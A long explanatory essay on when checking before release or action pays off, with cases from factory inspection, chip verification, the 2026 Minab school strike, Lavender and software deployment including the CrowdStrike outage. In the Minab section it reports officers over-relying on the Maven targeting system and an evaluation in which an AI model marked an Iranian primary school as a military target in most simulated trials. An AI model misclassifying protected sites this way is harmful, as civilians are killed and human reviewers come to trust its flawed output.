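The rule applies to one type of part at a time. It assumes that a bad part always makes the finished product fail a test before it leaves the factory, and that a good part never does. *k*₂ is therefore the cost of a repair inside the factory. If defective products reach customers, the cost is much harder to estimate. Baudin thinks the largest cost is damage to the company's reputation. If the true cost in the example were $1,000 instead of $100, the break-even point would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%.

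The rule also assumes that inspection is accurate. If inspectors catch only a fraction *c* of defects, inspection prevents only *cpk*₂ of the loss, and the break-even defect rate rises to *k*₁/*ck*₂. With a 75% catch rate, it goes from 0.5% to about 0.67%. The cost of good parts wrongly rejected would raise it further.

Above all, Deming assumed a stable process, in which each part has the same chance of being defective whether or not the previous one was. A factory that stops inspecting still has to check some parts occasionally and use a control chart to confirm that the supplier's process remains stable.

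In 1985 the inspection specialist Emmanuel Papadakis tested the rule against several examples from manufacturing. He reported that practice in these cases was consistent with the rule, and that inspecting every part saved money where the rule called for it. Deming had hoped that manufacturers would use full inspection only until they had improved the process enough to stop. But in several of the examples the process did not improve enough, even over a long period, and Papadakis concluded that full inspection would remain necessary indefinitely. His cases show that the rule can guide real decisions, but they are too few to represent industry as a whole.

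### Why a bad batch breaks the rule

The rule assumes that no batch was made while the process was out of control, which Papadakis called a critical assumption. Suppose a factory receives 100 batches of 1,000 parts, with the same costs as before. In 99 of them, every part is good. In the other, 200 parts are defective because the supplier set up a machine wrongly. The overall defect rate is 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%. This is below the break-even point of 0.5%, so a factory following the rule would not inspect any parts.

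| Policy | Average cost for 100 batches |
|---|---|
| Inspect every part | $50,000 |
| Inspect nothing | $20,000 |
| Inspect 20 parts per batch, and the rest of the batch if any is defective | About $1,700 |

The third policy, which the rule excludes, is by far the cheapest. Inspecting 20 parts from each batch costs $1,000 in total. A sample of 20 from the bad batch has about a 99% chance of including at least one defective part, in which case the factory can inspect the other 980 for $490. The remaining cost comes from the small chance of missing the bad batch.

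Sampling works here because the defects have a shared cause, so one bad part is evidence about its neighbours. It helps very little against rare, scattered defects. Baudin considers a supplier that delivered three defective parts in its last million. A daily delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 of them raises the chance that the rest are free of defects to only 99.7%. He recommends no routine sampling for such a supplier. If a defective part does turn up, he treats it as strong evidence that something has changed, and recommends inspecting everything until the supplier has fixed the problem.

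A machine working from a wrong instruction produces output much more like the bad batch. So Deming's rule is a poor reason to stop sampling automated output, even when the average error rate is low. The exception is when the fault can't be seen in a single item, as in the flu letters.

### Chip design, where the first production run is expensive

Chip engineers have unusually strong reasons to find mistakes before production. They write the design as code, simulate its behaviour and prove mathematically that parts of it meet their specifications. The factory then makes a set of masks, the stencils it uses to print the circuit onto silicon. A mask set for the 3-nanometre process costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. If the circuit is wrong, the company may have to correct the design and manufacture the chip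 again, which engineers call a respin.

Siemens runs the industry's best-known survey on verification, the checking of chip designs. It also sells software for this work, so it has an interest in describing the problem as serious. The latest survey, from September 2026, reports that verification takes 49% of project time on average. Yet only 5% of respondents achieved "first-silicon success", down from 14.4% in 2024. This means that the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production. Siemens' *Part 12* gives 24% for 2022 and about 30% for the two decades before that.

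The long decline is less certain than these numbers suggest. Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024 and warns against direct comparison with earlier years, according to its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. But Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes recruitment from several industry lists, the method the company now says it had just abandoned. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the latest survey had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on the kind of chip in question, so five per cent of that group is only 16 people. Designers of processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complex chips, were also especially well represented.

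Even if the 5% success rate is accurate, early checking may catch nearly all errors, because one surviving error can be enough to spoil a chip. Suppose a design begins with 1,000 errors and verification removes each with a probability of 99.7%. Three errors remain on average, and the chance that none remains is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The survey counts failures at the end and doesn't estimate how many there would have been without the checking.

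Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, which sells similar software, told Semiconductor Engineering for *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers also plan for as many as four respins. They use the first silicon partly as a very expensive prototype, on which they look for errors that simulation missed.

The errors that get past early checks are more informative than the success rate. Schirrmeister attributed 70% of respins in the 2024 survey to design errors caused by changes in the specification, but he then described them as misunderstandings of the specification, which is a different problem. Siemens likewise reported in 2022 that engineers often complained of changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications. Verification alone cannot correct any of these problems.

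Other failures appear only when the parts work together. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how every block of a chip can pass its own checks and the finished product still fail because of interactions between hardware, software and power use that different teams had checked separately or never written down. Harry Foster, who runs the survey, suggests in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that the range of things to verify may have grown faster than the industry's idea of verification, though he adds that the survey does not establish why first-silicon success fell.

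The same survey covers FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Their designers can correct many mistakes without a new mask set, but they spend about the same share of project time on verification, 51%. Of these designers, 98% reported at least one significant bug that reached production. Early checking on this scale evidently leaves errors in both kinds of chip, and the main difference is the cost of correcting them.

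### Why final testing survived

Final tests remained common even in industries that accepted Deming's advice. Baudin observed in 2012 that the best car manufacturers still tested every engine before assembly and had people inspect the paint by eye.

In some industries, nobody knows how to make the process reliable enough to skip a final test. Deming acknowledged that integrated circuits were an exception to his third point. A perfect design does not prevent flaws in individual chips, so manufacturers test the chips and discard the bad ones. Baudin gives the older example of lead shot. Workers pour molten lead through a sieve, let the drops harden and roll them down chutes. They keep the drops that are round enough to roll well and melt down the rest. Sorting is part of the method, and the rejects cost little because the lead can be reused.

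Rare mistakes can also justify a late check if they are costly enough. Deming accepted that inspecting every item might be necessary where safety was at stake. In Baudin's banking example, customers expect a computer to pay their utility bills without human help, but can expect a person to look at an occasional $300,000 transfer from Russia to the United States. The all-or-none rule supports treating the two kinds of payment differently, because *k*₂ is so much larger for the transfer.

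Other factories produce too little for automated inspection to be worth its cost. See and colleagues describe the Pantex nuclear weapons plant, which handles small numbers of components and still relies heavily on people to inspect them. One method is to apply a liquid that seeps into surface cracks and makes them visible. Inspectors elsewhere have detected only about half of the defects with this technique, so the plant's reliance on people reflects a lack of practical alternatives more than confidence in their accuracy.

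The purpose of late inspection has changed as well. Car and car-parts manufacturers took up Deming's third point in the 1980s, and aerospace companies followed. In reply to a reader, Baudin said that inspection continued, but its main function shifted from filtering out bad units to controlling the process and learning from it. When an engine fails its test, engineers now have a reason to investigate the machines that made it.

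Many final tests no longer depend on an inspector who may be tired. Automatic equipment tests finished chips and gives consistent results if technicians calibrate it properly. But people still have to program the equipment, and Baudin points out that the relevance of the results depends on how well they do it. If they leave a fault out of the test program, the equipment will miss it in every chip.

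## What happens when an error in a target list meets fast targeting?

An air strike can't be undone, so armed forces do much of their checking beforehand, on target lists that analysts may have begun compiling decades before a war. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. US records still listed the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years. Analysts had reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry.

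### How a building becomes a target

US planners treat a fixed site like the one in Minab as a "deliberate" target, which they choose in advance using intelligence and satellite images. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, sets out the six phases of targeting in the US military's manual, Joint Publication 3-60.

| Phase | What people do | Mistakes they could catch |
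|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander states what the attacks must achieve | A campaign with the wrong aim |
| 2. Target development | Analysts study possible targets and rank them | A building that is not what the file describes |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons to targets | A weapon that would do too much damage |
| 4. Commander's decision | The commander approves targets and assigns forces | A target not worth its cost |
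| 5. Mission planning and execution | Units prepare the attack and carry it out | A change since the last check |
| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts study the results | An error that may recur in later strikes |

Most of the work to identify a target happens in the second phase. Analysts research a site, record what it is and propose it for the target list. In target vetting, intelligence staff then check that the information behind the proposal is accurate. In target validation, officers and lawyers check that striking the site would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. An engineer would call both steps validation because both compare the list with something outside it.

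Some of these steps are compulsory. The manual requires officers to confirm that a site is a lawful military objective, using current data and intelligence from all sources rather than accepting a label inherited from a database. Military lawyers take part at each level of command, and a commander has to approve the target. But vetting, the step designed to check the accuracy of the data, is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did review its targets before attacking Iran, but it is unclear whether it used the vetting process.

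Reviewers normally have one more chance to catch an error when they recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel and look for changes. This comparison depends on someone already being suspicious, and military experts did not know whether anyone had requested it for Minab.

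### An entry that stayed wrong for years

The school building was once part of a compound belonging to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, its watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The separation was complete by 2017 at the latest, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

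In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office criticized long-standing deficiencies.

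The Defense Intelligence Agency continued to label the building as part of the base. Central Command officers reportedly used that label to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

Old images explain only part of the failure. The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The walls, entrances and playground were already there by then. A newer image would have helped only if someone had studied it for signs that the building's use had changed. Albergotti's sources say that officials failed to recognize subtle changes in the images.

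### The strike

US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026) said the air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time. The provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, while Just Security puts the strike between about 10.00 and 10.45. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Just Security counts three Tomahawk cruise missiles, while the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran counts two. Just Security reports that the head teacher moved children to a prayer room after the first missile, and that the second hit that room.

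Sources also differ on the death toll. The UN mission puts it at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Another UN document, from July, cites information that at least 168 people died but does not present this as a final count. Just Security reports at least 165 deaths, and Defense One (2026) reports 175.

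The UN mission also concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, rejecting the possibility that they had hit it by accident while attacking the base next door (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The missiles therefore seem to have hit the place planners chose. A check of whether the strike matched its instructions would have found nothing wrong, just as every flu letter matched the medical practice's list.

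A preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible, but the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October 2026. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) recounts a 15 October Bloomberg report that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. Much of what follows therefore comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists. Many of the articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so they are less independent than they look.

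### Why repeated reviews did not catch the error

Extra reviewers help most when they miss errors independently of one another, and they lose that independence when they all read the same database entry. If the entry wrongly lists a site as a naval facility, a lawyer can correctly conclude that a naval facility is a lawful target and still miss the error. Just Security argues that a legal review based on the outdated label would not have exposed the mistake.

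The chance of catching the error depends on how many reviewers look outside the target's file. Suppose each of four reviewers independently has a 10% chance of checking a recent image or searching for the site online, and that anyone who does so will recognize the school. At least one of them will recognize it 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of the time. One reviewer whose job always includes such a check would do better than all four.

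In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Crootof (2026) describes a programme to reduce civilian harm, which the Pentagon began in 2022 and which hired about 166 people. One reason for it was a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. By the time of the strike, the Pentagon had cut the programme's teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Bloomberg reported that nobody on any of the teams reviewed the Minab site beforehand.

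The old team might have read the same entry and missed the school too. But the cuts removed people who had a specific reason to ask who was inside a building.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for extra confirmation. If a careful check of one site took half an hour, checking 1,000 would take 500 hours, which is about three months of work for one person or just over six working days for ten.

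However, Central Command could have done some of this work well before the eve of the war. Albergotti reports that it compiled its list over decades, and the school stayed in the same place throughout, so staff could have checked the list when they were less busy. The rush made it harder to correct an old mistake at the last moment, but it does not explain why the mistake had lasted so long.

Fast targeting increases the number of wrong buildings a force can hit before it has a chance to recheck its list. One outdated entry puts one building at risk, but if the process for updating entries is poor, many others may also be wrong. Suppose 1% of the targets on a list were out of date. A force striking ten targets a day would hit its first wrong building after ten days on average, and could then recheck the rest of the list. A force striking 1,000 a day would hit about ten wrong buildings on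 the first day. Nobody has published the real share of outdated entries in the Iran list.

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources. At an average of about 42 targets an hour, a six-hour delay in stopping the attacks would allow about 250 more strikes from the same list. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would give staff a reason to look for similar errors before attacking more sites, though it would not have saved the children in Minab. A commander might reply that a pause in the first hours of a war would let the enemy recover and fire back.

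### What the Maven system did

The Maven Smart System is software that combines intelligence and helps people plan attacks. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon created to analyse large amounts of drone video. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected. The defence software company Palantir now develops the system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists target management, planning, object detection in images and generative AI among its functions.

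Officers at Central Command can plan a strike in Maven, which shows satellite images, radar and intelligence reports side by side. Albergotti reports that Maven can suggest targets, rank them and help match them to munitions. One component, Anthropic's language model Claude, quickly summarizes documents. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

Maven also recognizes objects in images. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, it was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts. But those figures have little bearing on Minab, where the building was already in the database under the wrong label and the reported failure was that nobody questioned it.

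### Two accounts of AI's part

In a March 2026 article, Albergotti blames people for the error. His sources, who include former military officials, say that analysts overlooked changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. They think AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can read far more material than human analysts, and a simple internet search might have revealed the school.

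Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, identified a third failure besides bad intelligence and outdated images. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven. Staff entered the Minab site into the system with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. Some users expected Maven to warn them about old records or contradictory intelligence, though it is not clear why.

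Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the information. This reasonably answers the charge that Maven created the error, but it doesn't settle whether officers checked less because they trusted Maven to check for them, which would be automation bias.

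The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People created the wrong entry and left it uncorrected for years before the war. Maven may then have made the entry look more reliable, because a site that a system recommends seems to have been checked. Just Security raised this possibility before Bloomberg's report. Crootof takes a similar view. She blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, but warns that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and makes people trust that data more.

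People still dispute whether officers would have found the school without Maven. They once spent hours on a list, which gave them more chances to notice a problem, but the earlier reviews had missed this one too. The internal inquiry may contain evidence on this, such as how long anyone looked at the Minab file. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may not have examined the target closely.

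Nobody can compare the error rates of strikes planned with and without AI unless records show which strikes used it. When Airwars asked about particular attacks for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether they had involved AI. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) examined early US use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

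### The changes since Minab

Palantir has since added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts want software to compare the target database automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person.

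Comparing the target list with a map might well have caught the error at Minab, because the school was on the map. Software can search for 1,000 addresses far faster than a person can, and it could repeat the search regularly so that an entry isn't trusted for years just because nobody has rechecked it.

But the software needs a second source that it can read. It would still miss the analyst's 2019 note if the note sat in an unconnected tool. A clinic that opened last month in a former barracks may have no website and may not be on any map yet, so every source available to the software could still wrongly list the building as a barracks.

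The AI may also misjudge the evidence it has. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by the evaluation company Vals, in which Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69% to 72% of simulated trials. The simulation did not test Palantir's new features, so the figure is not their error rate. The result is still a good reason to measure how often an automated check misses a protected building before relying on it. A report that the new features have caught "some" anomalies does not help much, because it leaves out how many they missed.

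Finally, staff have to investigate the warnings. If the software flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, they would have 50 cases to check, perhaps within a day. Officers may also treat the absence of a warning on the other 950 as clearance. Some already expected Maven to flag old records when they had no clear reason to, and they have more reason to expect it now that Maven has a feature for this purpose.

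### Belgrade, 1999: a slow process with the same weakness

This kind of failure can happen without fast software. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. That target was the only one the CIA proposed during the campaign.

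George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the mistake to Congress that July, but China did not accept the explanation. An officer had the correct street address but estimated its position on the map from the numbering of nearby streets, a method far too imprecise for aiming bombs. The databases that should have shown an embassy at that position did not contain the embassy's current location, since it had moved in 1996. None of the later reviews caught either error.

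Just Security mentions Belgrade as a case of an outdated map, but Tenet's account shows further similarities to Minab. Several reviews relied on the same incomplete data, so adding reviewers provided little protection. An intelligence officer also doubted the location and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead. In both cases, someone had noticed a sign of the problem, but the organisation had no reliable way to connect that observation to the target file.

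### Lavender: trusting a list after checking a sample

In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call* published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli military system, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system about 90% accurate, and the army then approved its wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

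The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The denial conflicts with the officers' account, and outsiders have not been able to examine the system.

If the officers were right, the sample check was a familiar kind of upstream check, and it was statistically sound for estimating the overall error rate. With a sample of 400, a measured error rate of 10% has a margin of about three percentage points either way. But 10% of 37,000 is 3,700 people, and the sample could not show which ones. The reported mistakes included people who shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. Finding such errors requires checking each person individually. At 20 seconds each, going through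 the whole list would take about 206 hours, which is fast only because each person would get so little checking.

The measured accuracy also depended on what the checkers counted as correct. If they used too broad a definition of a militant, they would have approved the same wrong names as the system. In Minab, one careful check against sources outside the file could have corrected the entry. Lavender would still have required thousands of separate decisions, even with a correct definition.

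### Does control during planning count?

In 2015, two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law, considered weapons that, once people have deployed them, select and attack targets matching certain characteristics without further human intervention. They argued that people can still exercise meaningful control over these weapons in the "wider loop", by choosing the target characteristics, weighing the legal questions and deciding whether to deploy them.

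In related research on how armed forces plan attacks, the Dutch legal scholar Merel Ekelhof found that control is spread across many people, including analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the planned target, and depends on the work of these people. Asking only whether the last person had control therefore misses most of the decisions that determine what the bomb will hit.

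Minab supports this description. The crew of a ship firing a Tomahawk cannot see whether the target is a school, so almost all the useful control came before the launch. But the case also shows that the wider loop can provide little control in practice, because the analysts, lawyers, reviewers and commander could all take part without any of them checking what the building had become.

The law of war sets a more demanding standard. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security describes these precautions as binding on all states through customary law. It adds that the duty to take "constant care"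 to spare civilians applies throughout planning and execution, even after a commander approves a strike.

This is a serious objection to ending oversight once a plan is approved, especially because the Dutch bodies' definition covers attacks that people cannot stop after launch. Defenders of the wider loop can answer that the law requires what is "feasible", and that commanders can meet the duty by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates. This answer is most convincing when the relevant facts are unlikely to change between the last check and the attack. An attack on a warship at sea within the next ten minutes fits that condition better than an attack on a building whose file is years old.

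Lawyers disagree about how serious a breach Minab was. Just Security argues that the failure to verify the target is very hard to reconcile with Article 57, but that a mistake based on old data probably falls short of a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which requires intent and knowledge. In September 2026, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said that US forces had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

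A late human check can also fail. Crootof cites the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew were present until the last moment, but they were under pressure and the ship's combat system had already labelled the plane as a fighter. They accepted the label despite data that contradicted it.

For a fixed building, a late check can be narrow and still useful. Someone who did not prepare the target's file compares it with a recent image and has the authority to remove the target if the two do not match. The check could continue during the attack. Just Security asks whether anyone assessed the first explosion in Minab before the later missiles arrived, or whether planners had programmed them all in advance. If they had, approval of the plan was the last chance to stop the missile that hit the prayer room.

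## What do software deployments show about approval boards, tests and staged release?

A software company can often withdraw a faulty release and restore the old version, whereas a navy cannot call back a missile after finding an error in its target list. The company can also give a new version to a few customers first and check for problems. Software teams can therefore choose between checking harder before a release and limiting how far a mistake spreads afterwards, and some have published detailed accounts of how their checks failed.

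### The path of a code change

Suppose a bank's phone app waits up to 30 seconds for the payments server to respond before telling the customer that a payment has failed. Customers complain about the delay, so a developer cuts the limit to three seconds.

In peer review, a colleague reads the one-line change and agrees with it. Automated tests then send trial payments through the app and confirm that they succeed. Next the change goes to an approval board, usually called a change advisory board. Its members authorize and schedule changes, and most of them work outside the developer's team. Once the board agrees, the bank releases the new version to 1% of its customers, and monitoring software counts their failed payments. If the count stays normal, the bank widens the release to 10% of customers and then to everyone. If it rises, the bank rolls the change back by returning to the previous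 version.

Peer review, tests and board approval are upstream checks because they happen before any customer uses the new version. Monitoring is a downstream check. Staged release is a downstream check for the first 1% of customers, who may suffer from a mistake, and an upstream check for the other 99%, because it can catch the mistake before they get the new version.

The bank's change is flawed because it shortens the waiting time for a payments server that usually answers within a second but takes about five on paydays. The tests missed this because they used a simulated server that always answers at once. The board sees only a form listing the shorter waiting time, a low risk rating, the passed tests and a proposed release time of 2 a.m. on Saturday. The board can use the form to work out whether another team plans to work on the same server that night and whether anyone will be awake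 to reverse the change, but not how the server behaves on paydays. An engineer who runs the server could have explained the problem in a minute, but nobody asked one. The board reviews the change before release but knows less about it than the colleague who read the code.

### A million changes at financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, studied how often technology changes go wrong. Its report, *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), covers more than a million changes that banks, insurers and other firms made in 2019. The regulator asked 23 firms for 18 measures each, including how many changes they had made and how many incidents (unplanned interruptions to a service or drops in its quality) had followed. It also examined complete logs from four more firms.

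About 1.6% of changes caused an incident. Firms classed nearly 68,000 changes as major (high-risk or high-impact), and these caused 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8%. The percentages are approximate because the review gives a total of 13,767 incidents in one place and nearly 20,000 in another.

Approval boards were one of the main controls on major changes. They approved more than 90% of the changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The FCA questioned whether such boards provided much assurance, and suggested that many of them did more to schedule changes than to assess whether they were sound.

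#### Riskier changes get more review

Major changes received the most scrutiny and still failed more than twice as often as changes in general. Firms review these changes more closely because they are riskier, so the higher failure rate does not mean the scrutiny is useless. In the invented figures below, review works much better on major changes, yet the failure rates are almost the same as those the regulator found.

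| | Major changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Would cause an incident without review | 10% | 2% |
| Share of those incidents that review prevents | 60% | 20% |
| Cause an incident after review | 4% | 1.6% |

Other invented figures could produce the same bottom row even if review prevented nothing. To tell the two cases apart, a firm would have to send some major changes to the board and let similar ones skip it, preferably choosing at random.

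The approval rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 3.8% of major changes cause incidents, a board that rejected exactly those changes would still approve about 96%. A year without any rejections is harder to defend, although teams may prepare more carefully or withdraw weak proposals because they know a board will question them. The important figure is the share of harmful changes that a board catches, but the review counts only the ones that boards let through.

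Similarly, firms often shorten the review of emergency changes, yet only 1.5% of these changes caused a new incident. The regulator points out that an incident is often already open when staff make an emergency change, so they may not record another.

On the lower count of incidents, more than 80% followed changes that were not major. Even a board that prevented every incident following a major change would therefore have prevented less than a fifth of the total, though perhaps a larger share of the serious ones.

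#### Small releases

Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases did better overall. Part of this advantage may come from how people count failures. Suppose a team has 50 changes ready, each with a 1% chance of being faulty. If the team releases them one at a time, 1% of its releases will fail on average. If it releases the same 50 changes together, the chance that the release contains at least one fault is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

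But when a small release fails, the team knows which change to suspect and can withdraw it without losing the other 49. Some of the larger firms told the regulator that they could not always keep releases small, because a change required by new regulations may have a fixed deadline and be hard to split up.

Firms that released often also had more automation and less old technology, either of which could explain their results. And firms that described more of their work as DevOps, in which developers and operations staff work closely together and usually release often, had a slightly higher failure rate than the rest. The regulator considered its sample too small to draw a conclusion from this.

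### What DORA found about outside approval

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software professionals about how their teams operate, how quickly they deliver and how often their changes fail, then looks for statistical relationships between the answers. Its 2019 research found that teams that needed approval from a board or senior manager outside the team tended to deliver more slowly. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failures.

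DORA attributes the result to the size of releases. When approval takes weeks, teams release many changes at once, so each release is riskier and has a larger effect if it fails. DORA advises having a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch faults early. Review by a colleague still satisfies the common rule that nobody may approve their own work. DORA also recommends using software to flag high-risk changes for extra scrutiny, and leaving boards to coordinate teams and improve the process.

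A survey taken at one time cannot establish that boards are ineffective. DORA observes that organizations often respond to failures by adding approvals. If so, the organizations with the worst problems would tend to have the strictest boards, and a helpful board might appear to make no difference. Respondents also report their own failure rates, which some may not know accurately.

The British data, which come from firms' own records, also give reason to doubt that boards catch much. However, the FCA found fewer incidents at firms whose arrangements for governing change had been in place for more than a year. Those arrangements include much more than boards, so the two studies are compatible. Together they provide fairly good evidence for moving detailed review to people who understand the change, but weak evidence for dropping review altogether.

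### CrowdStrike: a check that assumed the code matched its definition

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of attack. The company tests each new version of the program at length. Between versions, it sends out small files of detection rules so the program can recognize new kinds of attack quickly. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed millions of Windows computers around the world.

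CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure back to February of that year:

1. CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule to the program. A definitions file stated that rules of this type would receive 21 inputs, but the program's code supplied only 20.
2. Engineers ran 12 automated tests on the new type. In all of them the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts any value, so the program never had to look at the missing input.
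3. The new type also passed a stress test, and CrowdStrike sent customers several rules that used it. These worked, because they had a wildcard in the 21st field too.
4. On 19 July the company issued two more rules. One of them required a particular value in the 21st field.
5. A program called the Content Validator checked the new rules against the definitions file. It expected 21 inputs, as the file stated, and passed them.
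6. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st input, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed with it.

The validator correctly compared the rules with their definition. But the program's code supplied only 20 of the 21 inputs the definition required, and nobody had compared the code with the definition. A second validator that read the same file would also have passed the rules, just as several reviewers in the Minab case could all accept the same outdated label. A program that counted the inputs in the code would have caught the mismatch in February. CrowdStrike wrote such a program on the day of the failure and put it into use eight days later. It also corrected the code to supply the missing input.

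More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the missing input either, because the 12 tests used a wildcard in the 21st field. CrowdStrike now tests each field with a specific value. Falcon had also passed Microsoft's certification tests for Windows, but those used the rule files that existed at the time and could not cover one written later.

The company also added a check to Falcon itself. Before Falcon reads the inputs for a rule, the check compares their number with the number the rule expects. Like the wire in the General Motors welding machine, it runs the same simple test every time, regardless of what earlier checks missed.

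#### What staged release would have changed

CrowdStrike had not released the rules in stages. The fault crashed computers, so a staged release would have revealed it in the first group. If a company updates 1% of its million computers first, a fault of this kind crashes at most 10,000, provided the company waits for results and can stop the release in time.

CrowdStrike now sends new rule files to a small test group, then to progressively larger groups, collecting data from each before moving on. Customers can also choose where and when to accept the files. These changes matter especially because withdrawing a file does not restart a computer that has already crashed. Ten days after the failure, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

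How well a first stage works depends on how common the failure is. If a fault crashes a share *q* of computers, the chance that a first stage of *m* computers includes at least one crash is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

The table applies this to a first stage of 10,000 computers out of a million.

| The fault crashes | Chance of at least one crash in the first stage | Crashes if everyone receives it |
|---|---|---|
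| Every computer | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | 10 |

The faults most likely to get through are therefore those that affect the fewest computers. The calculation slightly overstates the chance of catching a fault, because staff might dismiss a single crash among 10,000 computers as bad luck. It also assumes that the first group resembles the rest. A company that releases first to its own employees may miss a fault that affects only ten-year-old laptops, because its employees don't use them.

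Waiting can also do harm. If a security company takes two days to distribute a rule, most of its customers are without it during that time, while attackers may already be using the method it detects. An hour between stages may be sensible for a rule against an attack in progress, whereas a new colour scheme can wait a week.

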